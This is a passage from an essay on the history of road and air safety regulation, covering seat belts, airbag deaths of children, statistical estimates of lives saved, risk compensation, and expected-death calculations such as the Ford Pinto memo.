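*Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (Ramsey, 2015) credits De Haven with inventing the three-point belt. Most accounts credit Bohlin, a former ejection seat designer, whose version people could fasten with one hand. Either way, the design existed at least eight years before the federal seat belt rule, and almost half a million people died on American roads from 1956 to 1967.

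Most of the people killed on US roads before 1968, when a federal rule required seat belts in new cars, would have died even if the rule had come earlier. Many were pedestrians, and most drivers would not have worn the belt. According to *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 review by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 per cent. But in 1983, fifteen years after the rule, only 14 per cent of drivers wore one. If people who wear belts crash as often as people who don't, belts prevent about 6 per cent of front-seat deaths at that level of use, and about 38 per cent at the 2009 level of 84 per cent. The delay in requiring people to wear belts may therefore have led to more deaths than the delay in putting belts in cars.

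Road experience did provide more convincing figures than a laboratory could have. In 1967 Bohlin reported on 28,000 Swedish accidents involving Volvos. Unbelted occupants had died at all speeds, but no belted occupant had died in a crash below about 60 miles per hour. But Volvo got these figures by selling a protective device and recording how well it worked, which is very different from selling a dangerous car and waiting to learn from the deaths.

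### Nader and the law of 1966

Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. In the first chapter he attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear wheels could tuck under the car in a hard turn and make it spin or roll over. In the rest of the book he distinguished the crash itself from the "second collision", when the occupants hit the inside of the car. Drawing on De Haven and Stapp, he argued that carmakers had known for years how to make the second collision less deadly but had spent their money on styling.

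The industry replied that drivers caused most accidents and that buyers would not pay for safety. Ford had promoted belts and padded dashboards in 1956, and many executives thought the campaign had hurt sales. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The trade association first asked Congress to let companies set voluntary standards, but later accepted national rules, which would at least spare carmakers from having to meet fifty different sets of state rules. Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a vote against it, and President Johnson signed it in September.

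Nader was probably wrong about the Corvair. Government engineers tested it in 1972 and found it no more likely to go out of control than some other cars of its time. The industry also had a point that customers would resist safety measures. New 1974 models would not start until the front occupants had buckled up, and drivers were so angry that Congress banned the requirement within about a year. Nader's argument about the second collision has held up much better. By later estimates, vehicle safety standards have saved hundreds of thousands of lives, though the economist Sam Peltzman objected that people in safer cars drive less carefully.

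Road deaths rose from 36,000 in 1961 to 51,000 in 1966, and the increase helped to pass the law. But about 38,000 Americans had died on the roads in 1937, when far fewer people drove, and Congress set no safety standards for cars then.

### Twenty-nine years to an airbag rule

John Hetrick applied for a patent on an airbag for cars in August 1952. His wife wrote to the car companies in Detroit. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* reports that some sent forms, which the couple filled in, but the couple never heard back.

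Federal regulators first proposed a rule on 2 July 1969 to require protection that worked without any action by the occupant, because so few people fastened their belts. They issued a final standard in 1971, but Ford's leaders had already lobbied President Nixon against it in person, and the carmakers went to court. The industry objected largely to the cost. In the same years, Ford staff weighed the price of safer fuel systems against expected deaths from fire. One administration replaced the rule with a plan for voluntary trials, the next restored it, and the one after that withdrew it. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that regulators had not given an adequate reason for the withdrawal.

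In July 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection starting with the 1987 models, but let them fit self-fastening belts instead of airbags. In *Air Bag Decision*, Nader complained that the chairman of General Motors and President Reagan had really made the decision, and that it covered only a tenth of the first year's cars. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags, with the last deadline, for light trucks, in September 1998.

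By a rough estimate, each year of this delay led to about 2,400 more deaths. NHTSA's estimate of the people airbags had saved rose from 27,022 in July 2008 to 28,244 in January 2009, or about 2,400 a year, when roughly four in five vehicles on the road had them. If the whole rollout had happened a year earlier, the country would by then have had one more year at about that rate. The real figure could be higher, because fewer people wore belts in earlier decades, and unbelted people had more to gain from an airbag. It could also be lower, because many more children rode in the front seat in the 1970s, where airbags could have harmed them.

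### The children

In a severe crash at 30 miles per hour, an airbag has less than a twentieth of a second to fill before the occupant starts to move forward. It comes out of the dashboard or steering wheel with great force and softens only once it is full. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, a statistical study for NHTSA, explains that anyone within two or three inches of the cover when the airbag deploys can be killed, even in an otherwise minor crash. A baby in a rear-facing seat is always that close. An unbelted child slides forward when the driver brakes, and short drivers often sit near the wheel.

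The federal airbag test made the danger worse. Carmakers had to show that the bag would protect an unbelted, man-sized dummy when the car hit a solid barrier at 30 miles per hour, and some did so with very powerful bags.

Engineers knew about the hazard from airbags more than twenty years before the deaths of the 1990s. For *Airbag Effects on the Out-of-Position Child* (1972), Patrick and Nyquist set off airbags against baboons of about a child's weight, in five positions. In 1974, Swedish researchers studied the effect on a standing child. Mertz, Driscoll and colleagues reported animal injuries ranging from none to fatal in *Responses of Animals Exposed to Deployment of Various Passenger Inflatable Restraint System Concepts* (1982), but warned that they had chosen harsh bags for some tests to produce severe injuries. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, and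 the bags killed two people, one of them an unbelted child who had slid forward during braking.

Regulators and campaigners had this evidence and misjudged it. NHTSA concluded in 1980 that airbags would, on balance, substantially protect small children. Nader demonstrated an airbag simulator on an unbelted three-year-old at a press conference in July 1977, according to Science Serving Society, a website critical of airbags that includes a photograph of the event.

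In 1991 NHTSA told parents never to put a rear-facing seat in front of an airbag. It confirmed the first death of a child from an airbag in 1993, and from 1994 it required labels that repeated the 1991 advice. Yet a press release of May 1995 still promised "excellent supplemental protection" to most children. Orlando Weekly reports that Volvo put a fuller warning on the dashboard and Saab put safety cards in the front doors, and NHTSA's chief lawyer later confirmed that the rule had allowed other companies to do the same.

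By the end of 1995 investigators had linked 30 deaths to airbags in crashes that people should have survived, 13 of them infants and children. Laboratory tests had already shown that an airbag could kill a child, but it took accident data to show that early airbags had raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age ten. This is the best support for the precedent argument in the history of the car.

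### The redesign and the balance of lives

NHTSA began a public campaign in October 1995 to move children to the back seat. In March 1997 it let carmakers replace the barrier test for unbelted dummies with a gentler sled test, so that they could use weaker air bags. Carmakers fitted these almost at once, in the 1998 and 1999 models, using technology they already had. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13 per cent.

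Kahane compared old and new designs over the same years, 1998 to 2003. Air bags of the old design killed 75 children in low- and moderate-speed crashes, or 353 per billion vehicle-years (one vehicle on the road for one year). The new ones killed 15, or 62 per billion, which is 83 per cent lower. NHTSA had predicted a fall of 44 per cent. Some of the difference may reflect who owned newer cars and where their children sat, but in a separate analysis of all frontal crashes, children in the front seat were also 45 per cent less likely to die with the new design. Regulators had feared that the new design might raise deaths among unbelted adults by as much as 16 per cent, but Kahane found no significant change for adults, belted or unbelted.

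Parents changed their habits as well. In 1996, 78 per cent of those surveyed thought a child of eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag, but by 2002 only 18 per cent did. In three states with good crash records, the share of children under four who rode in front fell from 26 per cent in 1995 to 8 per cent in 2001.

The figures for 1996 come from a notice NHTSA issued that November, and those for 2009 come from NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). The numbers of lives saved are estimates, while the deaths are cases that investigators confirmed.

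| | Saved by Nov 1996 | Killed by Nov 1996 | Saved by Jan 2009 | Killed by Jan 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,500 | 19 | 23,127 | 92 |
| Passengers | 164 | 32 (31 children) | 5,117 | 204 (191 children) |
| Total | 1,664 | 51 | 28,244 | 296 |

By 2009 airbags had saved about 95 people for each one they killed. For passengers in 1996, the ratio was only about five to one. Nearly all of those saved were adults or teenagers, and about 60 per cent were not wearing a belt. But almost two-thirds of those killed were children, who had no say in how an airbag worked and usually no say in where they sat.

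On these figures, a single year of delay led to about eight times as many deaths as the bags had caused by 2009. That is a strong argument against the long fight over the rule, but it does little to excuse the early design, because regulators could have required airbags sooner and also tested them with child-sized dummies close to the cover. Weaker bags protected adults just as well, and the advice to put children in the back cost almost nothing. The fix also came too late for cars already on the road. Nearly 90 per cent of the airbag deaths happened in vehicles built before 1998, and carmakers did not replace those bags as an airline would replace a faulty part.

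### Few deaths and a quick repair

In these cases the largest death tolls brought the slowest changes, so deaths alone don't explain why safety improved. Tens of thousands of people died each year for decades before there were federal standards, but regulators changed the airbag test less than two years after they had counted about 30 deaths. They acted quickly partly because the remedy was cheap, carmakers wanted it, and the public found it especially shocking for a safety device to kill children. But by the 1990s there was also an agency, which had no equivalent in the 1920s, that examined each suspected case, worked out what had killed the person and had the power to change the rules.

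The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached a similar view of injuries in general. They found researchers had made the most progress on road safety, where federal money had supported research and prevention the longest. Research on suicide and violence, which also kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, had lacked such steady support and had achieved much less.

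## Statistical studies of what made travel safer

### A century of falling death rates

Measuring the combined effect of these repairs on safety requires many years of data. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the US Federal Highway Administration, covers American roads for every year up to 2024.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
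|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2,144 | 2.08 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |

The fatality rate per mile driven fell by 94 per cent between 1923 and 2024. But people drove 39 times as far in 2024, so more than twice as many died that year as in 1923. The number of deaths peaked in 1972.

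NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* reports an estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02. The full-year rate for 2026 will probably be a little higher, because the second half of a year is usually more dangerous.

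The oldest figures are the least certain. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated the miles Americans drove until 1923, and the council puts that year's death rate at 18.65 rather than 21.02. That difference is small compared with how far the rate has fallen since.

The risk of flying has fallen faster, roughly halving every decade. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, measures the risk per boarding because most of the danger in a flight comes at take-off and landing. In *Airline Safety* (2019), he calls deaths per passenger mile "a troubled statistic". He estimates that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, one for every 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022 (ScienceAlert, *Study ranks air safety records*).

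In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a goal of cutting the passenger death rate on American airlines by 80 per cent from its 1994–1996 level by 2007. Barnett (2019) found that the risk fell by 98 per cent, from one death per 2.2 million boardings to one per 127.2 million in 2007–2015.

Deaths on board airliners rose to 394 in 2025, from 244 in 2024 and 72 in 2023, according to the International Air Transport Association's annual safety report (IATA, 2026). Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 429, including people who were not on the airliners. Two accidents, an Air India crash in June and a collision near Washington in January, account for more than three-quarters of the 2025 deaths on board.

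One year's total is weak evidence of a trend, though. Airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, compared with an average of six a year since 2021. If fatal accidents happen at random and average six a year, about one year in four will have eight or more. Over longer periods the rate has continued to fall, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026).

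### Why the curve is weak evidence

These falling rates, like those for flying from 1908 to 1912, don't by themselves show that people learned from deaths. The total number of deaths to date can only go up, so if the death rate falls for any reason, a graph of the rate against total deaths will look like learning. A graph of the rate against total miles driven, or against the date, would look just as good.

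A better test is whether safety improved faster when more people died. On American roads it didn't, at least not consistently. About 292,000 people died from 1926 to 1935, and the death rate fell by 11 per cent. About 307,000 died in the next ten years, and the rate fell by 29 per cent, perhaps partly because of petrol rationing and low speed limits during the war. From 1956 to 1965 about 393,000 died, but the rate fell by only 13 per cent.

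The curve doesn't show a clear effect from the 1966 safety law either. The rate fell by about 3.1 per cent a year between 1923 and 1966, and about 2.7 per cent a year between 1966 and 2025. The law may still have helped, because the rate had been rising for several years before 1966 and the easiest improvements may already have been made.

The death rate can also rise or fall without any change in what people know about making cars safe. It rose by almost a quarter between 2019 and 2021, although cars did not become worse.

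For airlines, differences between countries are more informative than the worldwide trend. Barnett found that in 2008–2015, one passenger died per 20 million boardings on airlines from rich countries, and one per million on airlines from the least developed ones. Investigators publish their reports on major crashes, so airlines in poor countries could read about the same accidents as airlines in rich ones. Most of the twenty-fold gap must therefore come from differences in something other than available lessons, such as differences in money, training or inspection.

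### How many lives each device saved

Charles Kahane, the NHTSA statistician who evaluated the airbag redesign, spent decades estimating how much each safety device reduced deaths. The agency compares deaths in cars of the same model built just before and just after the model got a device, and adjusts for other differences between them. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* then uses those results, along with the number of people who died, to estimate how many more would have died without the devices.

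Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on collisions in cars with airbags and steering columns that give way when the driver hits them. Airbags cut a belted driver's risk of death in such crashes by 25.3 per cent, so 510 would have died without them. Belts cut the risk by 42 per cent, so 879 would have died without belts or airbags. The steering columns cut the risk by 12.1 per cent, so 1,000 would have died if the cars had also had the rigid columns of 1960. The three devices would have saved 619 people, who don't appear in any record of fatal crashes.

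Kahane did this for every type of crash and every device that had a statistically significant effect on deaths. The total for 1960 to 2012 was 613,501 lives saved.

| Technology | Estimated lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 |
| Softer dashboards and head protection | 34,477 |
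| Side-impact protection | 32,288 |
| Better brakes | 18,350 |
| Child seats | 9,891 |
| All others | about 23,800 |

The number of lives saved by safety devices stayed at about 4,000 a year from 1978 to 1983. It then rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mostly because states began to require people to wear the seat belts that had been in their cars for years.

Kahane calls it "a leap of faith" to assume that the people who were saved exist, since nobody can identify them. To reach his total, he also assumes that Americans would have driven just as far and in the same way in 1960 cars. But he thinks that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed at home on weekend nights.

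Kahane's estimates, combined with the federal mileage figures, show roughly how much the devices explain. Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent per mile between 1960 and 2012. The estimates imply that deaths per mile would still have fallen by 58 per cent if vehicles had kept their 1960 technology and nobody had worn a belt. Better roads, less drunk driving and faster medical care probably explain much of that 58 per cent fall. His model also explains almost none of the long fall before 1960, when safety devices of the kind he studied were saving only about a hundred people a year.

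The agency's latest estimates run to 2019. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 27,723 of the 40,099 lives saved that year to federal requirements and the other 12,376 to equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* therefore gives the federal standards too much credit when it says they have prevented more than 860,000 deaths since 1968.

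These are good estimates of what the devices did, but they don't show how engineers invented them. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's total, and researchers had worked out the physics of belts in the 1940s and 1950s from falls, sled rides and laboratory tests.

### Do people drive worse in safer cars?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded of the first federal standards that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He called this the most confident result of his study. If he was right, cars would be a poor example for the precedent argument, because engineers would have learned how to protect people in a crash, but drivers would have cancelled out the whole benefit by driving more dangerously.

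Peltzman reasoned that drivers want to be safe, but also want to arrive sooner and concentrate less. If a crash is less likely to kill them, they have less reason to be careful, so in his view they will take more risks. Some of the danger then shifts to pedestrians and others not protected by a car. The economists Lave and Weber had suggested this in 1970, and Peltzman was the first to test it thoroughly.

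According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the standards Peltzman studied required belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, windshields that were harder to break through and energy-absorbing steering columns. He fitted a statistical model to yearly death rates from 1947 to 1965, based on factors such as income, drinking, speed and the share of young drivers, and used it to predict the death rate without the standards. The actual death rate was close to the prediction. Fewer car occupants died than predicted, but more people outside cars did. Peltzman's monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence slightly more cautiously, as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

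Peltzman's study came too early to measure the effect of safety devices reliably. Kahane estimates that they saved 2,226 people in 1972, when 55,600 died on the roads. That reduction, about 4 per cent, was small because many old cars were still in use and few people wore belts. A model fitted to 19 yearly figures could easily miss it. Peltzman's count of deaths outside cars also included motorcyclists, and motorcycling was growing quickly.

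Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. But Peltzman's claim was about total deaths, including those of people hit by cars, and he hadn't denied that occupants were better protected in a crash.

Later economists mostly found a smaller offsetting effect than Peltzman did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the devices' protection appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found that the standards reduced deaths substantially, with little or no sign of riskier driving. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*,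 found that changes in driving took away an important part of the benefit, though they couldn't measure it precisely.

All of these studies used totals for whole populations, which makes it hard to tell a change in behaviour from a change in who is driving. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) therefore used data on individual drivers in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. Careful drivers were more likely to get cars with airbags and antilock brakes. After allowing for this, they found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

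Drivers may respond to safer cars by taking more risks. Antilock brakes are likely to have this effect because drivers can feel them working. The Regulatory Review reports that in NHTSA's own evaluations, the brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths. Racing is another likely case. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same on average. But racing teams employ people to turn any spare safety margin into speed, and most commuters are not under that pressure.

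Kahane's method can't settle the matter, because much of it compares people's chances of surviving crashes that did happen. If belted drivers crashed more often or hit more pedestrians, it would overestimate the lives saved. Still, drivers would have to crash about 70 per cent more often to cancel a 42 per cent reduction in the risk of dying in a crash, and the later studies don't suggest anything so large for belts. Drivers probably offset part of the benefit of safety devices, and more of it with devices that help them control the car than with devices they notice only in a crash.

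### Do companies learn from their accidents?

Some researchers have compared companies in the same industry to test directly whether they learn from accidents. They record each company's accidents year by year, along with how much it flew, hauled or mined. They then estimate whether a company has fewer accidents after it or its competitors have had more, holding other influences constant.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied the accidents and lesser incidents of US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997 to see whether an airline learns more from similar failures or from varied ones. Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents, probably because variety leads people to search more widely, while a run of similar accidents invites an easy answer such as blaming the pilot. Repeated failures do have the advantage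 of being hard to ignore, as Haunschild and Ni (2000) explained in an earlier version of the study, also called *Learning From Complexity*. The benefit of variety held mainly for specialised airlines. Those with a broader business learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

Freight railways also sometimes learned from one another. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) examined the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway whose accident rate was close to the rate it aimed for learned mostly from its own experience, apparently because it saw little reason to study other railways' accidents. Railways whose rates were well above or below that level learned less from their own experience and more from other railways.

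Coal mines also became safer after disasters. Using records of American mines from 1983 to 2006, Peter Madsen (2009) found that mines became better at preventing disasters after having one themselves and after disasters at other mines. The second result matters more for the precedent argument. If people at one mine can learn from an explosion at another, the industry can learn from far fewer explosions than it has mines, and a company that hides what went wrong leaves others to learn the same lesson from another disaster.

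Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied the world's orbital rocket launches and found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. What they learned from failures also faded more slowly, and they learned more from larger failures than from smaller ones. This supports Wildavsky's view that there is no learning without error. But most orbital rockets carry no people, so most of these failures destroyed only a rocket and its satellite.

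An organisation can forget the lessons of even a terrible failure. NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Official investigators judged both accidents preventable and attributed them to both NASA's decision-making and the hardware.

A weakness of this kind of study is that when a run of bad luck ends, the improvement can look like learning. An airline that averages two incidents a year might have five in one year by chance. The next year it will probably have about two, even if nobody has changed anything. Researchers can reduce this problem by using long records and comparing companies, but they can't assign crashes to airlines at random. Companies may also record minor incidents differently after a serious accident, when everyone is paying more attention.

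The findings about which kinds of experience teach more are easier to believe than the finding that accidents reduce later accidents. Luck alone would not obviously make accidents with varied causes look more instructive than accidents with similar ones. It could more easily make large failures look more instructive than small ones, if organisations with very bad records had more room to improve.

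### Learning from people who survived

In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told the airline, which had just started an internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots. The warning didn't reach the pilots of TWA flight 514. Six weeks later they made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

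NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, largely because of that crash. The FAA asked NASA to run it because few pilots would admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of mistakes and close calls, including their own. Analysts remove the names and warn the industry if they see a hazard. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

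Some evidence suggests that fear of the boss hinders learning itself, not just reporting. Pilots learn from a dangerous moment by thinking about what they could have done differently. In flight simulator experiments, novice pilots who had to answer to supervisors were less likely to do this.

Flight-data monitoring finds events that nobody reports, or even notices. Airliners record hundreds of measurements during a flight, and the airline's computer checks them for departures from set limits, such as an approach that is too fast or a steep descent close to the ground. One hard landing may mean little, but if many crews come in too fast at the same airport, analysts can look for a cause in the procedure or the terrain and address it before anyone crashes. The pooled programme that Higgins admires combines such recordings with reports from many airlines.

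People choose whether to send reports, so a rise in the number may mean more danger or just more honesty. Recordings don't have that problem, but someone still has to decide which of thousands of small deviations to worry about.

Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) tested whether airlines improve after near misses. They used American data from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear sign of serious danger, even though these can have the same causes as a crash. People apparently took the harmless outcome as proof that the system worked.

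### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with PSA Airlines flight 5342 as the airliner was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The collision happened beside one of the most closely monitored airports in the world, half a century after NASA began collecting reports of close calls.

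The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, published a preliminary report in March 2025. It had reviewed records of about 944,000 airline take-offs and landings at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. On 85 of these, an average of more than two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

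The cause was easy to see on a map. A helicopter route along the Potomac River ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying at the highest permitted altitude could pass as little as 75 feet below a descending airliner. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and keep clear of them, even at night against city lights.

After the crash, the FAA stopped most helicopters from using that part of the river, which it could have done at almost no cost at any time in the previous three years. In January 2026 the safety board concluded that the FAA had put the route too close to the approach, had failed to review the route and the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of collision.

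This looks very like the kind of near miss that Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found airlines don't learn from. Each encounter ended safely, and after thousands of them the arrangement must have seemed normal. Cooke wrote in *Learning from Incidents* (2003) that many disasters follow this pattern, and that organisations had often ignored warnings from smaller incidents beforehand.

Defenders of the precedent argument could fairly say that the route was moved only after a crash, despite more than three years of detailed records. But as with the Grand Canyon collision of 1956, the deaths supplied the will to act rather than the knowledge. The case is also evidence that collecting reports of near misses is not enough. Somebody has to be responsible for reading them and have the power to close a route before anyone has died on it.

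### Could the lessons have come more cheaply?

Most of these studies provide evidence on whether accidents led to safer travel, but much less on whether people had to die for it. A proper test would compare companies that had fatal accidents with otherwise similar companies that had only near misses or test failures, to see whether the first group learned something the second did not, but nobody has run quite that comparison.

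In the airline study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, airlines improved after alarming near misses as well as after accidents, so at least some of the lessons were available without a crash. In the rocket study, organisations learned a great deal from losing rockets with nobody aboard. Neither study shows that organisations could have learned everything from near misses or uncrewed failures that they learned from fatal accidents.

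The recent history of airlines is also hard to explain if deaths are the main source of improvement. As crashes become rarer, there are fewer to learn from, so progress should slow. But Barnett told MIT News in 2020 that "the pace of improvement has not slackened at all", and his later figures, up to 2022, still fit a halving of the risk about every ten years. Worldwide, airlines could still be benefiting from old accidents, as new aircraft replace old ones and poorer countries adopt rules that richer ones wrote after crashes long ago. That explanation is less convincing for American airlines, which already had those rules in the 1990s and then cut their death rate by 98 per cent.

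Crash testing of cars combines learning from deaths with learning from experiments. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began to crash new models and publish ratings in 1995. IIHS researchers estimate that five of its tests, which use dummies, have saved nearly 50,000 lives. The institute chose each test by studying which kinds of crash killed and injured the most people, and engineers learned from the tests what to change. The deaths were useful in this way, but those people would have died whether or not anyone studied them. This is a reason to investigate every death carefully, but not a reason to release a car that one expects to kill people.

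Statistics are least useful for the kind of fault that best supports the precedent argument. A hidden crack like the Comet's causes no alarming near misses, and it brings down too few aircraft for any regression before someone finds it. To study such faults, one has to check the engineers' records for what they already knew, what they could have tested and what they chose not to test.

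## Documents in which expected deaths were calculated

Engineers and officials sometimes estimate how many people will die because of a design while there is still time to change it. Three such calculations are public: the failure rate that regulators allow in an airliner's systems, Ford's 1973 estimate of deaths from leaking fuel, and a US government forecast of further crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

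### One failure in a billion flight hours

An airliner has many systems, such as flight controls and electrical power, whose failure could bring it down. Regulators ask manufacturers to show that each such failure is "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about once in a billion flight hours or less. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, explains where the number came from. British regulators derived it for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, starting in the 1960s:

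1. Airliners of the time had a severe accident about once in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which makes one in every 10 million hours.
3. In the new aircraft, accidents of that kind should be rarer than one in 10 million hours.
4. Adding up the probabilities of every possible hazard was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the total.

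Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among an assumed 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions gives each one a limit of one in a billion per flight hour (1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000). The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and still uses the same limit. It sets looser limits for less serious failures.

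| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limit for a catastrophic failure is a thousand times lower than the accident rate the regulators started from, but much of that difference comes from dividing the total into shares. If an aircraft had 100 such failures, each exactly at the limit, they would destroy it once in 10 million hours, the same as the old rate for systems. The European version of the reasoning, reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), requires only that new designs be no worse than old ones in this respect.

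In practice the standard is stricter than the old record. Each of the 100 failures has to stay under the ceiling, so the total will be lower than the old rate unless all of them are right at the ceiling. Manufacturers also have to do more than show that a part is very reliable. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the previous version of the guide, engineers were to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and design the aircraft to survive.

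Nobody can test for a failure expected once in a billion flight hours, because that is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead multiply the probabilities of separate failures. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The result is badly wrong if one fault can disable both, and the FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough. The one-in-a-billion limit also relies on an assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. European regulators plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. Those aircraft have no accident record of their own and may have far fewer than 100 such possible failures.

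The British regulators treated the existing accident rate as a reasonable starting point, which is open to question. But they used past deaths to set a limit, not as a precedent for accepting risk. A new aircraft's systems could cause deaths at no more than the old rate, and the manufacturer had to show that it could do better before the aircraft carried paying passengers.

### Ford's fuel-fire memo

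Mother Jones (1977) published a table from an internal Ford memo on deaths from fuel leaks and fires. The magazine was campaigning against the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear collision could crush it. In the memo, written in 1973, two Ford engineers compared the cost of preventing some fuel leaks with the value of avoiding the resulting deaths, injuries and damage.

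| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Changes to cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The memo's arithmetic is right, except that it rounds the cost down to $137 million. The changes would have cost nearly three times what the benefits were worth. Many people concluded that Ford had decided to let Pinto owners burn to save $11 a car, and the memo became a standard example in business ethics courses.

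Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected this account in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. He pointed out that the memo was about a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over, and that it covered the whole industry. Ford had prepared the memo for NHTSA, the road safety agency, to argue against the rule.

The table supports Schwartz. Its heading refers to a "static rollover test", in which inspectors slowly turn a car over and measure how much fuel leaks out. The 12.5 million vehicles are roughly what all manufacturers sold in America in a year, whereas Ford made only about three million Pintos in a decade. The 180 deaths were therefore an estimate for rollovers in vehicles of every make, and the table has no figures for rear-end collisions. The $200,000 figure originated with NHTSA, which had published almost the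 same amount in 1972 as the cost to society of a road death, most of it lost production.

Schwartz also found that Pinto rear-end fires had not killed thousands of people, and WardsAuto, a trade magazine, acknowledged this after repeating the usual story. NHTSA had counted 27 deaths by 1977.

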